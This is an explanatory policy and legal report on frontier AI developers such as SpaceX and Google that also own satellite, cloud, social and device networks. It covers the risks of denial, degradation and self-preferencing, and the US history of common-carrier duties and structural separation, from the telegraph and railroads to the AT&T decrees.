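# AI Developers That Own Communications Networks: The Risks and the Law

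## Which AI developers own communications networks

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence also own networks that other people depend on. SpaceX, the rocket company that Elon Musk runs, sells satellite internet in more than 160 countries and other markets, and since February 2026 it has also owned the chatbot Grok and the social network X. Google makes the Gemini models and owns the Android phone system, YouTube and one of the largest cloud computing services. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and the big Chinese internet groups also both develop AI and own networks. These companies sell AI and control some of the routes by which users, rival AI companies and governments send and receive information. People disagree about how much that matters. Courts and legislators have argued since the telegraph over what the owner of a network owes to those who need it.

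A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. That level rises as the technology improves, and companies define it in their own favor. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its initial public offering, defines a frontier model as a "leading-edge, sophisticated large language model, such as Grok". Lange (2026), in *SpaceX Built an AI Business. Its Best Customers Are Grok's Competitors*, cites a ranking by web visits that put Grok fifth of seven major assistants. But visits measure popularity rather than capability, and SpaceX trains Grok on a computing cluster that draws about a gigawatt of power, so it seems fair to count SpaceX as a frontier developer. Amazon and Microsoft are less clear cases. Both train models, but their influence in AI comes mostly from selling computing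 to other developers and owning shares in them.

### Four layers

Communications infrastructure means the systems others depend on to send, store or receive information. It has four layers.

Access networks carry data between a user and the rest of the internet, by cable, mobile mast or satellite. Starlink, SpaceX's commercial satellite service, uses a dish to exchange radio signals with satellites in low orbit. At the end of March 2026, SpaceX counted 10.3 million subscribers and about 9,600 satellites. About 650 of those satellites connect directly to ordinary phones where no mast is in reach. SpaceX also sells Starshield, a secure service for governments and militaries that runs partly over Starlink's satellites.

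Clouds are data centres that rent out storage and computing over the internet. A hospital's records, a ministry's email and a rival AI developer's chatbot may all be hosted in the same buildings. Google Cloud took in $24.8 billion between April and June 2026, and its customers had signed contracts for a further $513.9 billion, according to Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly accounts of Google's parent company.

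People use social and messaging platforms to publish to one another or write privately. X and Grok together had about 550 million monthly users in March 2026, of whom 117 million used Grok's AI features.

The software in phones and vehicles is the layer users think about least. An operating system determines which apps a person can install, which assistant responds when they hold down a button, and what data the device sends to its maker.

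A message usually passes through more than one layer. Someone who posts to X from an Android phone over Starlink relies on Google's phone software, SpaceX's satellites and SpaceX's platform, and a fault or refusal at any of the three stops the post.

### Who owns what

The table lists each company's main businesses in December 2026. A dash means the company had no large business in that layer.

| Company (its AI) | Access networks | Clouds | Social and messaging | Phones and vehicles |
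|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (Grok) | Starlink, Starlink Mobile, Starshield | Data centres that it also rents to other AI developers | X | — |
| Google (Gemini) | Undersea cables | Google Cloud | YouTube, Gmail | Android, Google Play, Pixel phones, Waymo cars |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Undersea cables, many with partners | Data centres, mainly for its own use | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | Smart glasses and headsets |
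| Amazon (Nova) | Leo satellites | Amazon Web Services | Twitch | Alexa devices, Zoox cars |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Shares in undersea cables | Azure | LinkedIn, Teams | Windows, on computers rather than phones |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | — | Alibaba Cloud | DingTalk | — |
| Tencent (Hunyuan) | — | Tencent Cloud | WeChat, QQ | — |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | — | Mostly rents, above all from Microsoft | — | — |
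| Anthropic (Claude) | — | Mostly rents, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX | — | — |

During 2026, SpaceX held talks on a merger with Tesla, the carmaker that Musk also runs. The merger would have put Tesla's connected cars under the same owner as Starlink, X and Grok. The talks ended on 7 December after special committees at the two companies could not agree on valuation and other key terms, according to *Tesla, SpaceX end talks to combine companies over core disagreement* (Betz, 2026).

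### Control, stakes and contracts

Headlines about who "owns" an AI company run together ties of very different strength.

Control of a company is the power to choose its board and so what the company does. Musk controls SpaceX. His founder's shares carry ten votes each, and SpaceX expected him to hold about 82.4 per cent of the votes after the share sale. At Tesla he has only around 20 per cent, according to *Talks Fall Apart to Merge Tesla and SpaceX* (Landymore, 2026). The failed merger of the two companies shows the difference. Musk had said in October that merging them would be a good idea, but he stood aside from the talks because of his conflict of interest, and the deal fell through.

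A minority stake gives its holder a share of the profits and perhaps some say in decisions. Fortune (2026) reported that Google owned roughly 6 per cent of SpaceX at the end of 2025, and by June 2026 Alphabet valued its shares at $94.1 billion. Musk's votes leave Alphabet with very little say. Accountants recognise that an investor can have "significant influence" without control, but Alphabet books its SpaceX shares as ordinary marketable securities. Some stakes carry no vote. Amazon has described its holding in Anthropic as nonvoting preferred stock, as Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes. Others stop just short of control. In 2026 Alphabet arranged to move GFiber, its home-internet business, into a new company in exchange for cash, a loan note and 49.99 per cent of the shares.

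A customer contract involves no ownership, but it can create deeper dependence than a stake does. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, according to Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz used the same filing to put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic also rents computing capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). OpenAI is in a similar position. Cape Fear Advisors found that about 81 per cent of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, which is also one of its investors.

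Investments and supply contracts are often part of the same deal. *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a November 2025 deal in which Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Such deals link competitors to one another instead of dividing them into rival blocs. Google competes with SpaceX in AI, but also owns part of it and rents computing from it. Both companies supply Anthropic, which competes with them.

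### Why a company would want both

In economics, vertical integration means that one firm owns both a product and an input the product needs. Cross-ownership is a broader term for one owner's control of businesses in different markets, whether or not one business supplies the other.

There is a good business case for combining an AI developer with a communications network, because doing so can cut costs, save time and help fund construction. A firm that owns its inputs does not pay a supplier's profit margin or wait behind the supplier's other customers. The best evidence is SpaceX's own history. According to NASA figures that SpaceX cites, the first Falcon 9 rocket cut the price of reaching orbit to about $2,700 a kilogram, from a historical average of $18,500, and those cheaper launches made a network of thousands of satellites affordable. SpaceX says it can also train AI models "at lower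 cost and higher velocity" because it owns the computing, but it offers much less evidence for this, and the claim comes from a prospectus, which is written to sell shares. The effect on funding is easier to see. In 2025 the connectivity business, mostly Starlink, earned an operating profit of $4.4 billion while the AI business lost $6.4 billion, so satellite subscribers were in effect helping to pay for Grok. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that by the third quarter of 2026 the AI business had overtaken connectivity in revenue, at $7.56 billion against $5.25 billion. Much of the AI revenue came from leasing computing to others, and it can now help fund the network. In October SpaceX agreed to buy radio licences, for a reported $8 billion, to make its phone service work better indoors. It also planned to spend $35 billion to $40 billion on capital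 projects of all kinds in the last quarter of the year (Boucher, 2026, *SpaceX Q3 2026*), and few stand-alone satellite operators could raise sums like these.

### What an owner can do

A network owner's most direct power is to deny service. A satellite dish works only if the operator's network accepts it, so the operator can remotely cut off a single dish or every dish in a chosen area. If the operator closes the account of a rural clinic with no cable connection, the clinic is offline until it finds another provider, and there may not be one.

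Degrading service is harder to spot than denying it. Suppose a mobile carrier with its own AI assistant adds a second's delay to every reply from a competing one. The competitor's product still works, and many customers will assume the product itself is slow. A carrier can also target a user instead of a rival, by capping the user's speed or giving their traffic low priority when the network is busy. A unilateral restriction is a denial or slowdown that the provider imposes without the customer's consent or a court order.

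An owner can also favour its own AI, which competition lawyers call self-preferencing. For example, X users come across Grok inside X without looking for it, while a rival assistant has to win them over elsewhere. SpaceX told investors that this "deep integration" is a competitive differentiator. Many users presumably like having an assistant to hand, so it is hard to say when self-preferencing becomes wrongful. The case that it is wrongful is stronger when the owner also engages in foreclosure, which means blocking rivals or worsening their terms so that they lose an input or a route to customers and compete less well.

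Finally, an owner can use what it learns from traffic. Encryption hides a message's contents from the carrier, but the carrier can still see which addresses are exchanging data, when, and how much. A cloud company has to meter its customers' computing to bill for it. If one of those customers is a rival AI developer and its use suddenly jumps tenfold, the cloud company could guess, months before any announcement, that the rival is training a large new model. The owner of a public platform can read the posts themselves, and SpaceX describes X as a "data engine" for its AI.

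A company that can do these things may still have reasons not to. Contracts and privacy law rule out some uses, and a customer who feels mistreated may leave. Lange points out that Google and Anthropic would stop renting from SpaceX if they built enough capacity of their own, which gives SpaceX a reason to treat them well in the meantime. The risk of losing a customer restrains a company least when that customer would find it hard to leave. The clinic has nothing to fall back on, whereas Google has its own data centres.

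### Three kinds of harm

Critics of these companies tend not to distinguish between three complaints. The first is that competition suffers, because rivals lose ground for reasons other than the quality of their products and buyers end up with worse or more expensive AI. The second is that people lose a service they rely on. The third is that governments come to depend on a supplier and then have to stay on good terms with it.

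Each can occur without the others. A platform that puts its own assistant first may hurt competitors without disconnecting any users. An operator that cuts off a town may not harm competition, especially if it has no competitors there. An operator can also have leverage over a government without interrupting service. A defence ministry whose troops communicate through one company's satellites has a reason to be lenient with that company in a tax dispute or contract negotiation, even if nobody has made a threat.

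The evidence for each risk also differs. A competition case depends on market shares, prices and whether rivals have another way to reach customers. For a lost service, the relevant evidence is who went offline, for how long, and what notice they had. Leverage is the hardest to document, because the best sign of it is something a government did not do.

The complaints need different remedies, which is the practical reason for keeping them apart. Forcing SpaceX to sell Grok would remove its motive to favour Grok, but the resulting satellite-only company could cut off a clinic that relies on its network just as easily. A legal duty to serve all customers would help the clinic but do little for a rival assistant that cannot get a place inside X. A government can reduce its dependence on one supplier by paying for a second network for its army, but ordinary subscribers may never be able to use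 that network.

Owning an AI developer therefore matters more for some of the three risks than for others. Harm to competition in AI depends on it directly, since a network owner with no AI to sell has much less reason to hold back another company's. Loss of service comes from control of the network, which Starlink's owner had before it owned any chatbot. Leverage falls in between. SpaceX sells governments both satellite links and a version of Grok, so a state that buys both could lose both in a single dispute.

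States can also put pressure on the companies that own networks. They license networks, buy from them and can order them to cut people off, so an outage alone is not evidence of who chose it. The limits on Ukraine's military satellite service in October and November 2026, like earlier cases, raise the question of whether the company decided, whether a government told it to, or whether the two give different accounts.

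## The duty to serve everyone, from the telegraph to satellite internet

For centuries, English and American courts held that certain businesses could not choose their customers. An innkeeper with a free room had to take any traveller who could pay, and a ferryman had to carry anyone who came to the landing. Lawyers call a transport or communications business with this duty a common carrier. It must serve everyone on reasonable terms, without unjust discrimination. When the electric telegraph spread in the 1840s and 1850s, judges disagreed about whether telegraph companies were common carriers, partly because of liability. A common carrier had to pay for almost any goods it lost, and it was not obvious that a telegraph company should owe a merchant the profits from a deal spoiled by a garbled word.

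Congress attached a duty to serve everyone to a subsidy in the Pacific Telegraph Act of 1860 (*An Act to facilitate Communication between the Atlantic and Pacific States*). It offered up to $40,000 a year for ten years, plus the use of public land, to whoever would run a telegraph from the western border of Missouri to San Francisco. In return, the operator had to open the line to every citizen who paid, and could charge no more than three dollars for ten words. Government dispatches went first. All other messages had to be "impartially transmitted in the order of their reception", including those from connecting telegraph lines, so the operator could not hold back messages that another company had passed to it. In 1864 Congress put similar terms on an international line, which had to be open to the public "and to any other telegraph company".

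Neither law covered the whole telegraph business, and the 1860 promise of access for all citizens lasted only for the ten-year contract. By the 1870s Western Union had absorbed its main rivals and ran most of the national network.

### The election of 1876

The presidential election of 1876 is the standard early example of what a network's owner might do with it. Samuel Tilden, the Democrat, won more votes than Rutherford Hayes, the Republican, but the result depended on disputed returns from a few states, and Hayes became president. The legal scholar Tim Wu retold the allegations about the election in *The Master Switch* (2010). Allegedly, the Associated Press slanted its coverage towards Hayes and was the only news agency whose reports Western Union carried. Western Union also allegedly let Republicans read the Democrats' private telegrams while the result was still in dispute.

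The evidence of slant is fairly good. Western Union favoured the Associated Press, and William Henry Smith, who ran the agency's western branch, was a friend and political backer of Hayes. It is harder to show that this changed the result. The historian Ari Hoogenboom writes that a Republican general, Daniel Sickles, telegraphed four states on election night to urge "vigilance and diligence". Encouraging reports came back, and the managing editor of the *New York Times* hurried to Republican headquarters to say that Associated Press dispatches gave Florida and Oregon to Hayes. According to American Heritage, party leaders then wired their colleagues in the disputed states with advice such as "Don't be defrauded." These were ordinary telegrams, which Democrats could also have paid to send.

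The evidence of spying is weaker. Copies of Democratic telegrams leaked from Western Union's files to the press and showed Democrats trying to bribe the state boards that certified the vote. The leak proves that private messages were not safe with the company, but it came a few years later, so it doesn't prove that Republicans were reading them in November 1876. In 1878 House Democrats, who had a motive to find a scandal, set up the Potter Committee to investigate the election. American Heritage reports that the committee found nothing substantial linking Hayes to irregularities and did more damage to Tilden's reputation than to Hayes's.

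A duty to serve everyone could have forced Western Union to carry a rival news agency's reports on the same terms as the Associated Press's, but the Associated Press would still have been free to write what it liked.

### What sections 201, 202 and 214 require

In the Mann-Elkins Act of 1910, Congress extended common carrier duties to all interstate telegraph and telephone companies. It put them under the Interstate Commerce Commission, which remained busy regulating railways and did little about telephones. The Communications Act of 1934 gave responsibility for these companies to a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Title II of that act contains the rules for carriers, and three of its sections matter most here.

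Section 201 obliges a carrier to provide service when someone makes a reasonable request, at charges and on conditions that are "just and reasonable".

Section 202 forbids unjust or unreasonable discrimination, including undue preference for any person, class of persons or place. Different treatment is not always unjust, so a carrier can charge businesses more than households if it has a good reason, and it can disconnect people who do not pay. It cannot charge a newspaper extra because it dislikes the editorials, or charge its own subsidiary less than it charges the subsidiary's competitors for the same service.

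Section 214 requires a carrier to get the FCC's permission before it discontinues, reduces or impairs service to a community or part of one. Congress added this rule in 1943, when it allowed Western Union to absorb its last large rival.

A customer harmed by a carrier's breach of its duties can complain to the FCC or sue for damages. But the FCC can excuse carriers from some of the rules, and in the 1990s it stopped requiring mobile phone companies to ask its permission before discontinuing service. Protection against a cut-off therefore varies even among common carriers.

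### Common carriage and private carriage

These duties apply only to common carriers, and the 1934 act does little to identify which companies qualify, because it defines a common carrier, more or less, as a common carrier for hire. A federal appeals court set out a working test in *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. FCC* (1976), or NARUC, a case about companies that sold two-way radio service to businesses such as taxi fleets. The court asked whether the law required a company to serve everyone and, if not, whether there was reason to expect the company to offer service to everyone anyway. A company that decides case by case whether to serve a customer, and on what terms, is engaged in private carriage and has no duty to serve everyone. The court agreed with the FCC that the radio companies were private carriers.

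A common carrier does not have to be useful to everyone. A company that will connect any ship to shore can qualify even though most people do not own a ship. A company can also be a common carrier in one line of business and a private carrier in another.

Under the test, a company can largely avoid the duty to serve everyone by picking its customers, unless some other law compels it to serve them all. Picking customers is the behaviour the duty is meant to prevent. Defenders of the test would reply that a company which never offered service to the public has not led anyone to rely on it.

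### Broadband's changing status

Telephone companies fitted the old model well because they carried a customer's voice and did nothing else with it. Computers made that model harder to apply. In 1980 the FCC separated "basic" service, such as a phone call, from "enhanced" service, in which a computer processed or stored what the customer sent. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 wrote a similar division into law. A telecommunications service carries the user's information between points the user chooses, "without change in the form or content". An information service lets users do things such as store, process or retrieve information. A company is a common carrier for any telecommunications service it sells to the public, but not for an information service.

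Internet access has features of both, and since 2015 the FCC's answer has depended on which party held the White House.

| Year | Decision | Common carriage? |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | The FCC called internet access an information service, but called the fast phone-line connection to it (DSL) telecommunications | Only the line |
| 2002 | The FCC called cable internet an information service, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 2005 | No |
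| 2005–2007 | The FCC took the same view of internet access over phone lines, power lines and mobile networks | No |
| 2015 | The FCC under President Obama reclassified broadband, and an appeals court upheld this in 2016 | Yes |
| 2018 | The FCC under President Trump reversed the decision, and the same court upheld that in 2019 | No |
| 2024 | The FCC under President Biden reclassified broadband again, but a court suspended the order | Yes, on paper |
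| 2025 | The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the 2024 order | No |

The dispute was mostly about net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should not block or slow particular websites because of their content or a commercial deal. The FCC tried to enforce it in 2010 without classifying providers as common carriers, and lost in court in 2014. After that, it had to classify them as common carriers to impose the rule, but its 2024 order left out most of the common-carrier requirements in Title II, including price controls.

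Courts could uphold opposite FCC decisions because, under *Chevron* deference, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in June 2024, so the Sixth Circuit judges in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) had to find the best reading themselves. The FCC argued that a broadband company is only a conduit, and that Netflix or Facebook provides the information. The judges relied on the statute's phrase "offering of a capability". They reasoned that a provider that lets a customer fetch a film from Netflix's servers gives the customer the capability to retrieve information, even though the film belongs to someone else.

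The FCC objected that a phone company would then be selling an information service too, since a caller retrieves information from the person at the other end. The court answered that a thought in someone's head is not "information" under the statute until someone puts it in tangible form, whereas a website consists of stored data. This distinguishes a phone call from a web page, but it is less convincing for a live video call over broadband, where the provider also carries words between two people as they speak. However, the judges were classifying the whole product a customer buys, and most of what people do online involves stored data.

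Free Press and other advocacy groups that had defended the 2024 order said in August 2025 that they would not ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Judges no longer have to defer to the FCC, so a future commission would struggle to reclassify broadband on its own. A change would probably have to come from Congress or the Supreme Court. Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* notes that state net neutrality laws survived the ruling. California has one, so a broadband company that slowed a rival's chatbot for customers there could still be breaking the law.

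### How the law treats Starlink

Most FCC decisions about SpaceX concern radio. The FCC's *Authorization and Order* (2026) raised the number of second-generation Starlink satellites that SpaceX may operate to 15,000. It covers fixed satellite service, mobile satellite service and "supplemental coverage from space", in which satellites fill gaps in a mobile carrier's network using frequencies leased from that carrier. These service categories determine which frequencies SpaceX can use and which other operators it must protect from interference, but not whether it has to accept a customer.

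Whether SpaceX is a common carrier depends on the type of service it sells. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), which approved SpaceX's purchase of radio licences from the satellite company EchoStar, describes Starlink as "a satellite-based broadband service". The definition of broadband in the 2024 order covered mass-market internet access "by wire or radio", and an ordinary Starlink subscription fits it. Under the Sixth Circuit's reasoning, Starlink's consumer internet is therefore an information service, and SpaceX is not a common carrier when it sells it. This is an inference from a general ruling that did not single out Starlink, but using a satellite dish instead of a cable seems unlikely to change the answer.

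According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the company sells directly to business and government customers and is seeking major contracts with the United States and allied governments. If SpaceX negotiates each of those contracts separately, as seems likely for Starshield, the arrangement looks like private carriage under the NARUC test. A government customer would then have whatever protections it negotiated. Unlike other customers, the US government can also use the Defense Production Act to require companies to accept and prioritise orders for national defence.

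Phone service could become an exception. The FCC expects the EchoStar frequencies to let Starlink's direct-to-phone service expand from texts to "reliable mobile voice and data". Federal law treats a mobile service as common carriage if it is sold to the public and connected to the telephone network. If SpaceX starts selling ordinary calls in its own name, sections 201 and 202 would probably apply to the calls but not to the internet data on the same phone.

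SpaceX nearly accepted carrier duties in exchange for public money, much as the telegraph builders had in 1860. In 2020 it provisionally won about $886 million in an FCC auction of rural broadband subsidies. To collect the money, it would have had to qualify as a subsidised telecommunications carrier and offer phone service on common-carrier terms. The FCC rejected the application in 2022 because it doubted that Starlink could deliver the promised speeds, so SpaceX did not have to take on the duties attached to the subsidy.

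The FCC can still attach conditions to SpaceX's licences. When it approved the EchoStar purchase, it set deadlines for SpaceX to build the new phone network, comparable to those a ground-based carrier would face. Such conditions require SpaceX to make service available across an area, but not to keep a particular customer. For this deal, the FCC also relaxed its "discontinuance rule", under which companies lose their radio licences if they stop using their frequencies. That rule has little to do with section 214.

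### Clouds and social networks

Broadband's status was open to argument for decades, but the Sixth Circuit noted that everyone in its case agreed with the FCC that cloud companies and social networks offer information services. These companies store files, process data and publish posts, which goes well beyond transmitting messages. Cloud companies also sign individual contracts with their largest customers, so they would be hard to treat as carriers under the NARUC test even without the 1996 act.

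Social networks have a further defence, the right to free speech. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. Texas described the platforms as common carriers and barred them from removing posts for the viewpoint they expressed. Trade associations for the technology companies sued, and the cases reached the Supreme Court as *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). All nine justices agreed to send both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. A majority also said that a platform that selects and ranks posts for a feed is making its own expressive choices, as a newspaper editor does, and that the First Amendment protects those choices. Texas could not override them just to get what it considered a better balance of views.

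The decision gives the owner of X or Facebook a strong argument against any law dictating which posts it shows, but it does not settle what a state could require of other services. The majority noted that private messages might raise different questions from a curated feed, and it did not address feeds ranked only by what users do. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing separately, thought that courts should take the comparison with common carriers seriously. A company that rents out server space or delivers private messages unread makes fewer editorial choices than one that ranks posts, so its free-speech defence is probably weaker. It rarely needs that defence at present, since Congress has not imposed carrier duties on cloud services or messaging apps.

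### Cutting off three counties

Suppose a company decides to cut off every household in three rural counties because serving them costs too much.

Section 214 applies when a traditional landline telephone company wants to end service. Under the procedure that the FCC long used, the company first tells its customers in writing when service will end and how to object. It also notifies the state's governor and utility regulator, among others, and applies to the FCC. Customers then have a few weeks to comment. The FCC considers how much people need the service, what it costs the company to continue, and whether there is an adequate alternative at a reasonable price. If the FCC does not step in, the application is granted automatically, after about one month for most companies and two for a dominant one. Many applications are granted this way, so section 214 mainly gives customers time to find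 another provider, though it can also give them a hearing.

Suppose the company instead wants to stop serving the local offices of one political party. Section 214 may not help the party, because no community loses its telephone service. The party would rely on section 201, which requires the company to provide service on reasonable request, and section 202, which forbids unreasonable prejudice against a class of persons. It could ask for damages as well as reconnection.

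Starlink could do either of these things without applying to anyone, because no section of Title II covers its broadband. Its customers have to rely on their contract, which reserves the company's right to suspend or end accounts. A customer who thinks SpaceX has broken the contract can bring a claim, but the company wrote the terms and can revise them. Federal communications law sets no minimum notice period for the households in the three counties and gives the political party no right to equal treatment. State consumer law may still forbid misleading or unfair conduct, and a federal civil rights law from 1866 forbids refusing a contract because of the customer's race.

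SpaceX could reasonably defend its freedom to refuse or disconnect customers. A satellite can carry only so much data to one area at a time, so a company that had to accept everyone might slow service for all its subscribers there. It may also need to disconnect a stolen or hacked dish within minutes. But the old rules made some allowance for both problems. Section 201 requires a carrier to meet only reasonable requests, and carriers have always been able to disconnect customers who misuse the network. Proposals to make Starlink a common carrier would place one new burden on SpaceX, which is having to justify its decisions to a regulator.

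### Customers outside the United States

Even that change would leave out most of Starlink's customers. In the application that the FCC approved in May 2026, SpaceX counted just over two million subscribers in the United States, out of more than six million worldwide. The Communications Act covers communication by wire or radio that begins or ends in the United States. An American duty to serve would probably not protect a clinic in Kenya that exchanges data with a hospital in Nairobi through a ground station outside the United States, even though an American company controls the satellites.

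The clinic's own government can set rules, because SpaceX needs a licence from each country's regulator to provide service there. The regulator could include a duty to serve or a notice period in the licence. But it would struggle to enforce that condition against a company with few assets in the country. Its strongest sanction, withdrawing the licence, would also cut off the clinic.

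## Rules that kept network owners out of other businesses

A network owner with a duty to serve everyone can still compete with its own customers, so someone has to monitor how it treats them. Structural separation removes the owner's motive to treat them badly. A strict version bars the owner from owning businesses that depend on its network. A milder version lets it run such businesses only at arm's length, through a separate company. American lawmakers, regulators and courts tried both versions in the twentieth century, usually alongside a duty to serve.

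### Railroads and coal

By 1900 six railroads owned about 90 per cent of the country's anthracite, a hard coal. Independent mines had to ship their coal over the same railroads, which refused them enough wagons. Federal law already banned such favouritism, but Congress went further with the commodities clause of the Hepburn Act of 1906. The clause barred a railroad from carrying across state lines any goods it had produced, or in which it had "any interest direct or indirect", apart from supplies for its own use. The legal scholar Lina Khan (2019) recounts in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* how lobbying narrowed the bill. Oil and gas interests got pipelines left out, and senators won an exemption for timber.

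States such as Pennsylvania had encouraged the railroads to buy mines, and the railroads resisted selling them. The government sued six companies, and in 1909 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the clause but read it narrowly. A railroad could carry coal it had mined if it sold the coal before the journey began, and it could carry coal owned by a genuinely separate company in which it held shares.

That left room for companies that were separate only on paper, and the Court spent the next decade closing this loophole. In 1911 it ruled against a railroad that used its shares in a coal company to run it like one of the railroad's own departments. *Out of Coal Trade*, a newspaper report of the decision, said officials expected the railroads to be out of the coal business. In 1915 the Court ruled against another railroad, whose vice president was also president of the coal company. By the 1920s the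 test was control rather than formal ownership. The railroads still dominated coal, though, partly because J.P. Morgan and other large banks had interests in both industries. Congress eventually dropped the clause. According to Khan, lawmakers generally ended such rules once producers had other routes to market.

### AT&T's promises of 1913

AT&T, the parent of the Bell telephone companies, faced thousands of competitors after Alexander Graham Bell's patents began to expire in 1893. Its market share fell from 95 per cent in 1894 to 49 per cent in 1907. It responded by buying rivals and refusing to connect its lines to the rest. In 1909 it bought roughly 30 per cent of Western Union, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*.

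The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1913, while the postmaster general was pressing for public ownership. Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice president, settled the case with a letter that became known as the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T promised to sell its Western Union shares, stop buying independent telephone companies and connect the independents to its long-distance lines. Only the sale separated two businesses, telephone and telegraph. The financier George Perkins criticized it in *Interview with George Perkins, December 1913*, arguing that the alliance with Western Union had lowered rates and given the public the "night letter", a cheap overnight telegram.

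The promise to stop buying rivals soon weakened. History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted* says the attorney general accepted some local mergers in 1914. From 1917 AT&T could buy a competitor if it sold as many telephone lines to other independents. Ajit Pai, then a Republican member of the FCC, called the whole settlement a triumph for AT&T in his *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai at TechFreedom's Forum* (2013). He argued that AT&T and the independents swapped territories until few towns had two companies. An independent that connected to AT&T's long-distance lines also had to use them exclusively, so it had little reason to help build a rival network. Pai was arguing against new regulation, but he could cite the FCC's own 1976 conclusion that the commitment ended serious competition between AT&T and the independents. *100th anniversary of the Kingsbury Commitment*, by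 the consumer group Public Knowledge, is more favorable and treats the promise to connect rivals as an early step towards later interconnection law. Both accounts can be true, because customers of small companies gained long-distance calls while AT&T lost most of its local competition.

### The 1956 decree and its patents

In 1949 the Justice Department sued again, alleging that AT&T's manufacturing arm, Western Electric, had monopolised telephone equipment. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. The decree left AT&T intact but confined it to regulated communications and required it to license all its existing patents without charge. Some of those patents came from Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented, and had little to do with telephones.

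The effect of the patent licences has been measured better than that of any other remedy in this history. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues matched Bell's patents with similar patents from other companies and compared how many later inventions built on each group. Inventors built more on the Bell patents after 1956, and the increase lasted. A 2017 working paper by Watzinger and colleagues estimated the increase at 17 per cent and found that young and small companies accounted for most of it.

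However, the increase occurred only outside telecommunications. A likely reason is that AT&T still ran the telephone network and bought its equipment from Western Electric, so an inventor with a better telephone exchange had hardly anyone to sell it to.

### Telephone companies and computing

By the 1960s, companies were selling computing over telephone lines. A customer could send payroll records from a terminal to a distant computer, which did the calculations and sent back the results. These companies depended on telephone carriers that wanted to enter the same business. A carrier could install its rivals' lines late, give them worse lines, or use its telephone profits to undercut their prices. The FCC studied the problem in a series of proceedings called the Computer Inquiries.

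The FCC's first Computer Inquiry ended in March 1971 with a four-to-three vote, according to History of Computer Communications. The FCC left data processing unregulated because hundreds of firms already competed in it. A carrier with revenue of more than $1 million a year could enter the business only through a separate corporation with its own accounts, officers, staff and equipment, which the FCC called "maximum separation". The carrier had to offer its lines to everyone else on the same terms as to its own affiliate. AT&T could not enter at all, because the FCC believed that the 1956 decree already kept it out.

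The FCC did not rely on a ban on discrimination alone because it doubted that it could enforce one. Favouritism took many subtle forms, and a firm that received worse service might never find out. The commission also stopped carriers from using spare network capacity for data processing. It accepted that the rule could waste money, but it wanted the capacity kept free for breakdowns and thought the danger of abuse outweighed the savings.

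Rivals also feared that a carrier might pass their plans to its computing affiliate, because they had to tell the carrier what they planned to offer when they ordered lines. There is a similar worry about cloud companies today. The FCC thought the risk was low because most rivals would buy lines from AT&T's companies, which had no computing affiliate, but it promised to treat any misuse of the information as a serious breach.

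The 1971 rules depended on distinguishing communications from data processing. Routing a message counted as communications, and calculating a payroll counted as data processing. Many services did both. An airline's network, for example, might pass messages between ticket offices and update the list of free seats. The FCC decided such cases one at a time by asking which function was predominant, as *Computer & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Federal Communications Commission* (1982) explains. These decisions became harder as carriers put more computers into their networks, and in 1976 the FCC opened a second inquiry.

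In 1980 the FCC replaced the test of which function predominated with a division between basic and enhanced services. Basic service was plain transmission, and anything beyond it was enhanced and unregulated. The FCC also limited the separate-subsidiary rule to AT&T and GTE, the two largest telephone groups. Other carriers could run both businesses together if they separated basic transmission from their enhanced services and sold that transmission to competitors on equal terms.

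### The breakup of AT&T

In 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T for a third time. It alleged that AT&T used its local telephone monopolies against competitors by refusing them connections and giving them inferior maintenance. Under a 1982 settlement, AT&T gave up its local companies and kept its long-distance, manufacturing and research businesses. William Baxter, who ran the department's antitrust division, reasoned that a regulated monopoly will try to take over any neighbouring market that needs its service, and that regulators cannot reliably stop it, so the remedy was to put the monopoly under different owners. The local companies had to stay out of long distance and give every long-distance carrier access "equal in type, quality, and price" to AT&T's.

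Judge Harold Greene, who oversaw the decree for twelve years, added a rule of his own that barred AT&T, for at least seven years, from publishing news or information electronically over its own network. He reasoned that even a short delay could ruin a competitor's news service and that publishers had no realistic alternative to AT&T's lines.

AT&T's share of the long-distance market fell from about 90 per cent in 1984 to around half by the mid-1990s. Prices fell too, but the breakup was not the only cause. Fibre-optic cable made calls cheaper to carry, and the FCC cut some of the fees that long-distance companies paid to local ones. Local service remained a near-monopoly. Congress ended the decree in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, expecting local companies and long-distance carriers to enter each other's markets. Many of them merged, and in 2005 one of the former local companies bought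 AT&T and took its name.

The local companies also wanted to sell computing services. In its third inquiry, the FCC decided in 1986 that requiring separate subsidiaries had harmed the public too much by reducing efficiency and innovation. A telephone company could not, for instance, simply add voicemail to its exchanges. The FCC proposed to let the companies combine the two businesses if they opened the basic parts of their networks to competitors on equal terms, protected customer information, and kept accounts that would expose any subsidy from telephone bills.

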